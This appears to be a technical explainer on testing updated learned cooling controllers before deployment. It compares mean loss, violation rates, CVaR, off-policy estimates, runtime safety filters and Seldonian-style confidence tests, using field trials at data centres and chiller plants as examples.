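# Deciding whether to deploy an updated learned controller by its constraint violations and tail risk

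## What a deployment test decides and what it can measure

A learned controller is a program that runs physical equipment using a rule fitted to data, whereas older controllers use rules that engineers wrote by hand. Data-centre cooling is one of its best-documented uses. Sensors report temperatures, flows and electrical load, and the controller sets fan speeds, valve openings or temperature setpoints. It should keep the servers cool with as little electricity as possible. Weather, equipment and server load change, so the operator retrains the controller from time to time, and each new version may be better or worse than the old one. The promotion gate is the test a new version must pass before it replaces the one in service.

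The savings are large enough to make operators want the new version. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, a university and a mixed commercial building. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of 14–21% in a production data centre in China, with no safety violation in 2,000 hours. Live trials like these are still scarce, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that deployment evidence has not kept up with the algorithms.

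Cooling failures are rare and expensive. On 28 November 2025, one at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on the CME derivatives exchange for more than ten hours, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Staff had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, and no learned controller was involved. Data-centre operators aim to be running 99.999% of the time, according to Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025). That allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so a ten-hour outage exceeds a century's allowance.

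### One plant and its log

Suppose a server hall's cooling controller acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The cold aisle, from which the servers draw their cooling air, must stay at or below 25 °C, the threshold in the hall that Zhan and colleagues controlled. The operator has an updated controller ready and a log of every sensor reading and action from past days.

The policy is the rule that maps sensor readings to control actions. It may always give the same action for the same readings, or it may attach probabilities to several actions and draw one. The running policy is the controller that produced the log, and the candidate policy is the updated one under test. A trajectory is one evaluation unit of operation, here a day. The loss, written $L$, is a number per trajectory for which higher is worse, such as energy cost plus damage, or peak temperature. (Most of the reinforcement-learning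 literature counts rewards, for which higher is better, so signs flip between papers.)

The right way to reduce 288 readings to one number depends on whether they measure energy or temperature. The energy bill is a sum, so low use in the afternoon can offset high use in the morning. A temperature limit concerns the maximum over the trajectory, because later cooling doesn't cancel heat damage and a day that averages 23 °C may include ten minutes at 31 °C. Luo and colleagues accordingly built a system that learned to predict average power over a window of time, but the highest or lowest reading in that window for each of its 24 sensor limits.

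A violation is a day on which the maximum goes over the limit at least once. Other ways of counting can give very different figures. In their laboratory comparisons, Zhan and colleagues report the share of time steps above the limit. If 288 of the 28,800 readings taken over 100 days are too hot, they may all fall on one day or be spread over 96 days, three to a day. The share of hot readings is 1% either way, but the share of days with a violation is 1% in the first case and 96% in the second.

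Most plants also have a runtime safeguard, such as an interlock, action filter or fallback controller, that acts during operation whatever the policy proposes. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the building management system checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. The candidate's behavior in service therefore depends on both the policy and the safeguard.

### Mean loss, violation rate and CVaR

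A gate can test three quantities. One is the mean loss, $\mathbb{E}[L]$, the average over all the days the candidate might face.

Another is the violation rate, $p$, the probability that a trajectory breaks a stated limit at least once. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method for training controllers under such a limit and writes the requirement as $\mathbb{P}(C(\tau) > \ell) \le 0.02$, meaning that the cost $C$ of a trajectory $\tau$ may exceed the limit $\ell$ in at most 2% of trajectories. The paper calls this a value-at-risk constraint. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost exceeded in only a fraction α of trajectories, so requiring that at most 2% of trajectories exceed the limit is the same as requiring the 2% VaR to be at or below the limit.

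The remaining quantity is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of trajectories. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed it for managing portfolios. It has a convenient form as a minimum:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{c}\left\{\, c + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(L-c)^+\right]}{\alpha} \right\}$$

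Here $(L-c)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $c$, and zero on days when it doesn't. Raising $c$ by one unit adds one to the first term. It also reduces the excess by one unit on every day whose loss is above $c$, which lowers the second term by the share of such days divided by α. So raising $c$ lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction α of days lie above it, and the sum reaches its minimum at the VaR. There the sum is the VaR plus the average excess over it on the worst days, which equals the average loss on those days. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008), like many finance papers, uses α for the confidence level, so its 95% is the 5% tail here.

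The three quantities can rank the same two controllers differently. Suppose controller A costs 100 every day, while controller B costs 90 on 99% of days and 500 on the 1% of days when it overheats.

B's mean is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 500 = 94.1. Its worst 5% of days consist of the 1% that cost 500 and another 4% that cost 90, so its 5% CVaR is (0.01 × 500 + 0.04 × 90) / 0.05 = 172. The minimum formula gives the same value at $c$ = 90, where 90 + (0.01 × 410) / 0.05 = 172. Other thresholds give larger values, such as 180 at $c$ = 100 and 362 at $c$ = 80.

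| Quantity | Controller A | Controller B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 100 | 94.1 | B |
| 5% VaR | 100 | 90 | B |
| Violation rate | 0% | 1% | A |
| 5% CVaR | 100 | 172 | A |

A deployment test based on the mean replaces A with B, but a test based on the 5% CVaR keeps A, as does one that requires fewer than one bad day in a hundred.

The mean includes the damage from overheating, but it depends on the cost assigned to an overheated day. B has the better mean until that cost reaches 1,090, and the assumed 500 is wrong if the true cost is closer to that of the Chicago outage. The violation rate doesn't depend on that cost, so it stays at 1% whether an overheated day costs 500 or 50,000. CVaR reflects both the frequency and the size of the damage, but it depends on α. At α = 100% it equals the mean. B has the lower CVaR for any α above 41%, and once α is 1% or less, B's CVaR is the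 full 500. The 5% VaR favours B because the overheated days all lie beyond the cut-off. As Sarykalin and colleagues point out, the largest losses can grow a great deal without changing VaR.

CVaR is easy to miscalculate when many days share the same loss. B's worst 5% includes some of the days with a loss of 90 and leaves out others with the same loss. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to such cases by including just enough of the tied days to fill the tail. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) gives a small example with losses of 0, 10 and 50 at probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The worst 10% of outcomes average 30, but all outcomes at or above the VaR of 10 average only 20. For controller B, averaging all days at or above the VaR would include every day, since each has a loss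 of at least 90. The "CVaR" would then be 94.1, and the gate would promote B.

Real controllers show the same conflict. Zhan and colleagues ran several methods for six hours at each of three load levels on a small testbed of 22 servers, with the temperature limit lowered to 22 °C. Two of the comparison methods saved energy but broke the limit. The new method kept to the limit and was still efficient, so a plant doesn't always have to break the limit to save energy.

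### Estimating a candidate from another policy's log

The figures for A and B were given, but an operator has only a log of what happened under the running policy. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under one policy to estimate how a candidate policy would perform. The oldest general method reweights the logged days so that together they resemble days under the candidate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, credits this method to a 2000 paper by Precup, Sutton and Singh.

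The importance weight $w$ is how many times likelier the logged actions are under the candidate than under the running policy. With $n$ logged trajectories, the estimate of the candidate's mean loss is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i .$$

Suppose the controller chooses once a day between a normal and an economy fan setting. The running policy picks economy with probability 20% and the candidate with probability 60%. An economy day in the log then has weight 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a normal day has weight 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Suppose the log covers 100 days, with 80 normal days that cost 100 each and 20 economy days that cost 90 each. The plain average of the log is 98, which is the running policy's average daily cost. The weighted estimate is (80 × 0.5 × 100 + 20 × 3 × 90) / 100 = 94, which matches the average daily cost the candidate would have, 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94.

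The estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as every weight is finite. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) states this condition for this simple setting. In practice, the condition requires coverage, which means that the log must contain, with positive probability, every action the candidate would take in the states it would reach.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a particular log. If the running policy had happened to choose economy on 25 of the 100 days, the same sum would give 105, more than any single day cost. A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of $n$, which here gives 93.3. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that this normalised version is slightly biased but converges to the correct value as data accumulate. For a real day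 of 288 decisions, the weight is the product of 288 ratios. Such products are noisy because they shrink towards zero on most days and become enormous on a few.

The same weights can be used to estimate the violation rate and CVaR. Replacing $L_i$ with 1 if day $i$ broke the limit and 0 if it didn't gives an estimate of the violation rate. Doing the same for whether the loss exceeded each possible level gives an estimate of the candidate's whole loss distribution, from which CVaR can be calculated. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach.

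Technology companies already use such gates for lower-stakes decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a platform that decides when to send users notifications. Estimators run automatically on the old policy's logs, and the results determine which new policies are worth a live test on part of the traffic. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) also recommends screening policies on logs before testing them live, on the grounds that log-based estimates are too error-prone to settle a deployment alone. A live test of controller B could overheat the hall, which is a more serious risk than annoying some users with notifications.

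### Confidence bounds and the two errors of a gate

An estimate can fall below the true value by chance, so a careful deployment test compares the limit with an upper confidence bound, a number that lies above the true value except with a chosen error probability δ. The method in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule, deploying only policies whose upper bound on risk is below a threshold. It assumes that a known safe policy is available as a fallback. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the amount of data grows. The experiments cover tasks such as question answering and medical claims, but none involves a physical plant.

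The running policy is the natural fallback. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) allows any existing deployment to serve as the fallback if its own risk is within the tolerance. An operator should check this condition, since Luo and colleagues found that the hand-written controller at one of their sites also broke the stated limits at times, in some cases because the limits were too tight.

When no test run has a violation, the number of runs gives a simple upper bound on the violation rate. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tests each plan in 200 missions, and a plan with no violations gets a 95% upper bound of 1.5%, because a plan with a true rate of 1.5% would complete 200 missions without a violation only about one time in twenty. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.5% of days for Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a violation,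 if those hours are treated as 83 independent days under a single policy. Controller B, which overheats on 1% of days, would have a 43% chance of no violations in 83 days.

A gate errs when it promotes an unsafe candidate or blocks a safe one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), on comparing robot policies, gives the corresponding terms for a test of whether a new policy is better. A type 1 error is declaring the new policy better when it isn't, and a type 2 error is missing a real improvement. Which error is called type 1 depends on which hypothesis the tester treats as the default, so it is safer to describe each error in words.

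The choice of δ limits only the risk of promoting an unsafe candidate. The air-mission paper, which sets a 5% limit on the violation rate, warns that a policy with a true rate of 3–4% will usually fail to obtain a bound below that limit. With 200 runs, the bound is below 5% only if there are four violations or fewer. A policy with a true rate of 3% meets this condition in about 28% of tests, and one with a rate of 4% in fewer than 10%. The paper reasonably calls a failure to meet it inconclusive, but a gate that requires proof of safety will still block the candidate. The plant then loses the savings until the next attempt. With 2,000 runs, the 3% policy would pass almost every time and the 4% policy about two times in three, but at one trajectory a day, those runs would take five and a half years of operation.

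## The case for testing average performance and leaving limits to safeguards

An operator could test only a candidate's average energy use and rely on runtime safeguards to keep the plant within its limits. The main argument for this is that average energy use takes far less data to measure than the rate of limit violations. Suppose two controllers run the plant on alternate days for three months, so each gets 45 days, and daily energy use still varies by 10% (one standard deviation) after correcting for weather and load. The measured difference between the controllers then has a standard error of about 2%, so a true saving of 9% would be easy to detect. Over the same 45 days, a controller that overheats the hall on 1% of days has a 64% chance of never overheating it.

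A safeguard works without an estimate of that 1%. It checks every action against the latest sensor readings, and it can stay in place when the operator retrains the controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes safety filters as independent of the policy, checking each proposed action and changing it only when it would be unsafe. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) starts from a fallback controller that already reaches its goal, perhaps inefficiently, and adds a learned policy to improve performance. The designer then doesn't have to prove that the learned policy reaches the goal by itself, which is hard to prove for a neural network.

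### How a filter enforces a limit

A filter has to check where the plant is heading as well as its current state. A hall at 24.9 °C is within its limit, but if the chillers have just stopped, there may be no fan setting that keeps it there. Designers therefore look for an invariant set, which is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the plant inside the set. If the whole set lies within the limits and the plant starts inside it, the filter can always find a safe action.

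Schoellig and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. One is to compute the largest such set in advance, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the plant. Another is to limit how fast the plant may approach the edge of the set. With a limit of 25 °C, for example, the rule could be that the gap to the limit may shrink by at most half between readings. At 24 °C, the next reading may be no higher than 24.5 °C, and at 24.8 °C, no higher than 24.9 °C. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that obeys the rule. This works only if the cooling units are always strong enough to slow the rise that much. A third way, the predictive safety filter, lets an action through only if it can find a backup plan for bringing the plant to a small set of safe states afterwards.

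In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested a filter on simulated data centres. The filter changes the controller's proposed action only as much as needed for a thermal model to predict no overheating. It led to 94.5% to 99% fewer violations than the usual alternative, which subtracts a penalty from the controller's reward when the hall gets too hot. The thermal model used the physics of heat flow, so the team could fit it to logs of safe operation. A neural network in the same role needed examples of unsafe operation, which a real operator would rather not collect.

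### The Trane chiller experiments

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tried this approach on real equipment. Their controller ran chiller plants, which cool the water for a building's air conditioning. Every five minutes it set 12 quantities, such as water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could check the action constraints exactly before acting but had to predict the sensor readings.

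At each step, the controller generated up to 100,000 actions that met the action constraints. Ten neural networks, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, then predicted the energy use and the limited sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The controller dropped an action if, for any upper limit $u$,

$$\mu + k\,\sigma > u ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $k$ was set to 1. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the mean prediction is 44.7 °F. The action survives if the spread is 0.2 °F but not if it is 0.4 °F. From the surviving actions, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a further allowance for uncertainty.

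This margin is thin, because if prediction errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread, an action at the cut-off would still have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. The spread also leaves out any error that all ten networks share. Luo and colleagues therefore promised only that the controller would meet the sensor limits if its predictions were correct. The plants tolerated small violations.

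The team had safeguards besides the filter. Control returned automatically to Trane's existing rule-based controller if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if the filter rejected every action. Staff could also switch the learned controller off, and someone at Trane had to switch it back on.

In the live comparison, the two controllers ran on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The trials lasted three months at each site and produced the 9% and 13% savings. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity. The learned controller met the sensor limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the rule-based one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the results as two field experiments, which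 are weaker evidence than a broad and lasting rollout.

These averages don't describe any single version of the controller, because the team retrained the networks every day. Savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from extra data, software fixes or autumn weather. To measure the effect of one change to the model, they would have needed to run two versions side by side for longer than the trial allowed. Measuring average energy use takes less data than measuring rare violations, but it is still too slow for deciding whether to deploy each update to a controller that changes this often.

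The team instead decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual behaviors. They collected a few dozen relationships that engineers expected and past data supported. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needs 800. A test takes a logged moment with two chillers running at low load and changes only the number of chillers, from two to one. It then compares the model's predicted change in power with the expected change. The team scaled the errors to make them comparable across relationships and averaged them into one score.

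The tests revealed models whose predictions did not depend on the controller's actions, a fault that ordinary prediction error had not shown. The team kept changes that improved the score even when they made ordinary prediction error worse, which was sensible because a controller chooses between actions by their predicted effects. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that studies of prediction models rarely connect their accuracy to the energy a site later saves.

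As a promotion gate, though, the score has two weaknesses. First, it is an average, so it can hide a serious error. With 30 relationships, an error of 3 on one and none on the rest gives the same score, 0.1, as an error of 0.1 on all of them. Second, the same networks predicted both energy use and the sensor readings subject to limits, so each new model also changed the filter. One of the best arguments for relying on safeguards is that the filter stays the same through retraining, but at these sites only the outer layers, such as the return to the rule-based controller, stayed the same.

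### Temperature penalties in a production data centre

Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limit into the training of the controller. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from logs alone, with 20 months of data from one server room and 15 from another. The controller learned to maximise a reward that falls with fan speed, valve opening and temperature. Each cold-aisle sensor, reading $T$ °C, subtracts

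$$\beta \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,T-25}\right)$$

from the reward, where β is a weight. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C, and above that it grows by about one per degree.

The data centre's operator put more cooling units under the controller as it performed well. At first the controller ran four units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the other six or seven. It then ran six, and finally all of them. The team measured the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. Compared with conventional control, this ratio was 14–18% lower when the controller ran four units, about 16% lower with six and 20–21% lower with all units.

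The record of 2,000 hours without a violation mixes these stages and bounds the violation rate only loosely. In the main comparison, the learned controller ran all units for 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other. In a separate 14-day run, it controlled only four units, so conventional controllers could have made up for some of its mistakes. The conventional controller also kept temperatures below 25 °C for the 14 days after that run, so the comparison can't show which controller is less likely to overheat the room.

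Zhan and colleagues say they selected the best-performing models for deployment using offline policy evaluation and "open-loop inspections", which usually means examining a model's proposed actions without sending them to the equipment. Some model will always rank first, even if all of them are unsafe, so a ranking needs a separate pass mark to work as a gate. The expansion from four units to six and then to all of them was closer to a gate, because the operator allowed each step only after the previous stage had worked.

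On the team's small testbed, an earlier cooling controller called CCA and a general offline method called CQL were the two methods that saved energy but broke the limit. A gate based only on energy would have favoured them over more cautious methods. The team didn't try the comparison methods in the production rooms, because it couldn't be sure they were safe.

### Penalties and constraints

A supporter of testing the average could answer that the mean loss accounts for safety if it penalizes each violation by the right amount. Suppose each degree of extra warmth saves $2 an hour. With a penalty of $1.50 for each degree-hour above the limit, the cheapest policy is to run too hot all the time, but with a penalty of $2.50 it is to stop at the limit. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, where any local optimum is also the best overall, a large enough penalty of this kind gives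 the same solution as a hard limit whenever the limit can be met. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the result doesn't apply there.

Rarer failures need much larger penalties. For controller B, which overheats on 1% of days, the break-even penalty for an overheated day was 1,090. If B overheated on 0.1% of days, it would be 10,090. Someone therefore has to set this penalty, but Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from the people who ran the plants. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* warns that tuning a penalty can take too many resources, and that fixing one in advance can produce an unsafe policy.

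Zhan and colleagues scaled each penalty by its average size in the logs rather than by its cost. This makes the energy and temperature penalties similar in size, but it does not reflect the damage that heat would do. They also multiplied the temperature weight by 5 and by 10 and ran each version for six hours at low and at high load. All versions stayed below the limit and used similar amounts of energy, so the team concluded that the reward needs little tuning. That may be true in ordinary conditions, but the runs were too short to show how the weight matters during a heatwave or an equipment failure.

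The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Because the reward adds up over time, five minutes at 31 °C adds about the same penalty for a sensor as an hour and a half at 24 °C, before discounting. The limit should prevent the first, but the second is acceptable.

Penalties work better when failures are frequent and cheap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a learned controller that restocks warehouses for Alibaba's Tmall shopping site. The company values a one-percentage-point cut in the share of days when a product is out of stock as much as a two-day cut in the time goods sit in storage. It chose the controller after offline tests on 55,000 ninety-day trajectories of its own data, and a 2024 pilot covered a tenth of its international products. By October 2025, the controller handled every product on the site. Products run out often enough for a company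 to learn what that costs, but a data-centre operator may have to estimate the cost of an outage it has never seen.

The survey also covers a DeepMind controller for video compression. Its designers found it hard to tune a single penalty weight for different videos, so they compared each run with earlier ones, first on how far it exceeded the data limit and then on picture quality. A promotion gate can use the same order by rejecting candidates that break the limits and choosing the most efficient of the rest. This removes the need for a penalty weight but requires a way to estimate violations.

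Another option is a budget for the expected amount of violation. If $c_t$ is the violation at step $t$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

This is a common formulation in safe reinforcement learning, but it allows large excursions as long as they are rare. Suppose the budget is one degree-hour above the limit per day, on average. A controller that lets the hall run 5 °C above the limit for four hours on 5% of days, and never exceeds the limit otherwise, uses exactly that budget. It would overheat the hall about 18 times a year. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects that a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs.

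Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluates standard algorithms with expected-cost budgets on benchmark tasks and reports substantial violations in the highest-cost episodes. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the average cost of the worst tenth. The tasks involve simulated robots rather than cooling plants, but the budget has the same mathematical form in both.

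### What safeguards change

Safeguards address these problems better than penalties do because they change how much the policy's mistakes cost. Suppose a filter prevents 95% of the overheated days under controller B, and each day on which it prevents overheating costs 100, the same as a day under controller A. If the safeguard is instead an interlock that shuts down part of the plant, each such day might cost 300.

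| Controller | Mean loss | Violation rate | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| B alone | 94.1 | 1% | 172 |
| B with filter | 90.3 | 0.05% | 96 |
| B with interlock | 92.2 | 0.05% | 134 |

With the filter, B is better than A on the 5% CVaR as well as on the mean, and it overheats the hall about once in five and a half years. A gate that tested B without its filter would reject a controller that performs better in service. If the filter is running during a live energy test, the measured energy also includes the extra energy used by its interventions, including the needless ones.

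B with the filter has a lower 5% CVaR than A only if the filter prevents at least 90% of the overheated days. Someone has to establish that success rate, and it concerns the same rare events that made B hard to test. The guarantees that Schoellig and colleagues describe don't remove the problem, because they hold only for the assumed model of the plant. Some hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, while others ensure only that the plant will stay within its limits with some probability. An operator who can't bound the disturbances has to estimate another small probability.

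The policy and the safeguard can also fail for the same reason. At one of the Trane sites, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The learned controller learned this difference and set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at the 45 °F limit. That was correct because the main sensor defined the limit. If the main sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the water would have been too warm, and a filter that used the same sensor would not have intervened. Luo and colleagues found sensors that drifted, stuck at one value or gave impossible readings, and they noticed some of these faults only after the learned controller had lost control of the plant.

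Wang and colleagues point out a different weakness in fallback controllers. If the fallback takes over only once the plant becomes unsafe, the plant must enter at least one unsafe state each time. Switching earlier avoids this but causes more interruptions. Interruptions can be harmful too, since an interlock that stops a chiller to protect its compressor also stops the cooling. In the table, the interlock prevents as many overheated days as the filter does, but B's 5% CVaR is still worse than A's.

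*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) opposes relying on safeguards. It accepts that filters and failure detectors make operation safer, but argues that industrial plants still need a test to decide whether to deploy a policy at all. It attributes the rarity of learned controllers in process industries to the lack of such a test. Its main measure is the false-go rate, which concerns decisions to deploy a policy that should have been held back, and its fallback is a conventional controller. The evaluation used a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant, so the test is still unproven on live equipment.

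The two positions are compatible if the gate tests the candidate together with its safeguards. The operator would record average energy use, how often the safeguards intervene, and what each intervention costs. Interventions are usually more common than violations, so a trial of a few weeks can show whether a new version relies on its safeguards more than the old one did. If retraining also changes the filter, as it did at the Trane sites, the new filter needs its own test that includes faulty sensors and failed equipment.

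## The case for testing an upper bound on the violation rate

An operator can also test how often the candidate and its safeguards together break a limit. Before the test, the operator sets a tolerable violation rate, $p_{\max}$, and promotes the candidate only if the upper confidence bound on their violation rate is at or below $p_{\max}$. With this rule, the operator doesn't have to put a price on an overheated day, and a low energy bill can't make up for frequent overheating.

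The rule involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Setting $p_{\max}$ = 1% means the operator accepts one bad day in a hundred at the plant. With δ = 5%, a candidate worse than that has at most a 5% chance of passing because the test data are misleading.

The rule also puts the burden of proof on the candidate. If the operator blocked a candidate only when the data showed a violation rate above 1%, almost any candidate would pass a short trial.

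### The Seldonian safety test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built this kind of test into the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An algorithm $a$ receives data $D$ and returns a policy $a(D)$, and a function $g$ is positive when the policy's behavior is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

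$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

For a limit on the violation rate, $g$ is the policy's violation rate minus $p_{\max}$. The probability is over the logs that could have been collected. If 1,000 operators each collected their own log and ran the algorithm with δ = 5%, at most about 50 should receive a policy that exceeds the limit.

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial, sets out the usual procedure:

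1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one policy.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that policy.
4. Return the policy if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The data used to choose a policy are kept separate from the data used to test its safety, because a policy chosen for looking safe on some data will usually look safer on those data than it is. The safety data played no part in the choice, so the bound computed from them remains valid. A companion tutorial, UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, uses 40% of the data to choose the policy and 60% to test it, and calls this split arbitrary.

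For controllers, Thomas and colleagues set the limit relative to the running policy. The user can label each logged trajectory −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 if not, without needing to know how often such events occur. The algorithm then looks for a better policy whose violation rate is no higher than the running policy's.

One test of the Seldonian algorithm used simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with one day per trajectory and a measure of dangerously low blood sugar as the undesirable outcome. A conventional algorithm often chose doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. However, 200 trials without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%.

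Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the same steps to three small language models. Their method trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a learned measure of harmfulness below a limit. During training it enforces a stricter limit than the final test does, because repeated checks on the same data make a candidate look safer than it is. The final test uses held-out prompts. If $\bar z$ is the average harmfulness of $m$ responses and $s$ is their standard deviation, the upper bound is

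$$\bar z + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution. A model that fails the test yields "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

This bound limits average harmfulness, which can stay low even if a few responses are very harmful. It is also approximate and a poor choice for rare yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a cooling controller runs for 100 test days without a violation. The mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the bound is zero and the controller passes any limit. A controller that overheats the hall on 1% of days has a 37% chance of running for 100 days without a violation.

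Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues also used, avoids this error because it holds for any outcome between fixed limits. Its upper bound is the average plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. With no violations, that bound falls to 1% only after 14,979 days, or 41 years. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives the same bound after 299 days, so the choice of bound can matter as much as the amount of data.

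### The "unresolved" verdict

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) train controllers under a limit on the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a threshold. One of their two algorithms tests its candidate on fresh trajectories and accepts it only if the estimated violation probability plus a margin is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "UNRESOLVED", which is a better name than "no solution found" because the test may have failed only for lack of data.

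Testing a single limit takes $2\ln(2/\zeta)/\rho^2$ fresh trajectories, where $\zeta$ is the error probability and $\rho/2$ is the margin. With a 5% error probability and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 74,000 trajectories. Because the formula works for any violation rate, it gives a larger number than necessary when the rate is close to zero.

Lu and Yi's main experiment used the other algorithm, which learns a model of the system and computes a pessimistic violation probability from it. The algorithm had to run a battery on a simulated power grid, a standard test network with 14 nodes. The total line overload over a trajectory was allowed to exceed a threshold in at most 15% of trajectories. They compared the algorithm with a method that kept the average total overload below 15% of the threshold. Limiting the average gives the same guarantee, because if more than 15%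 of trajectories exceeded the threshold, the average would exceed 15% of it. But it also rules out many policies that exceed the threshold in at most 15% of trajectories.

With 5,000 simulated samples for each combination of state and action, the algorithm that bounded the rate chose the best allowed policy in all 60 trials. The method that bounded the average found no policy at any sample size up to 10,000. With a million samples, that method's policy earned 0.2% less than the best policy, so the main advantage of bounding the rate directly in this task was needing less data.

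### How many clean runs a test needs

Suppose the operator runs the candidate itself for $n$ independent days. If its violation rate is $p$, the chance of no violation is $(1-p)^n$. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough clean days that a 1% candidate would produce such a record at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1 .$$

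So passing the test requires 299 days without a violation. For a 5% limit, the same calculation gives 59 trials without a violation, the number that *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* uses in an example.

A good candidate can easily fail the test, which requires 299 days without a violation. A controller with a true violation rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would fail 45% of the time. Controller B with its filter, which overheats the hall on 0.05% of days, would fail about 14% of the time.

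The operator can reject fewer good candidates by running a longer test and allowing a few violations. In each test below, a candidate with a 1% violation rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Violations allowed | Days needed | Years | Chance that a 0.2% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 1.3 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 1.7 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 2.1 | 93% |
| 4 | 913 | 2.5 | 96% |

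The operator must choose the test before it starts. If an operator plans for 299 days and extends the test to 473 after a single violation, a candidate with a 1% violation rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The zero-violation test has the practical advantage that it can stop at the first violation. A candidate that overheats the hall on 5% of days would fail after about 20 days on average, having overheated it once. Under the test that allows four violations, the same candidate could overheat the hall five times before the operator rejected it.

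Even the shortest of these tests takes longer than many versions of a controller stay in use. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day at the Trane sites. An operator who wants to test this way has to retrain less often, test in many halls at once, or use a simulator.

### What 2,000 clean hours show

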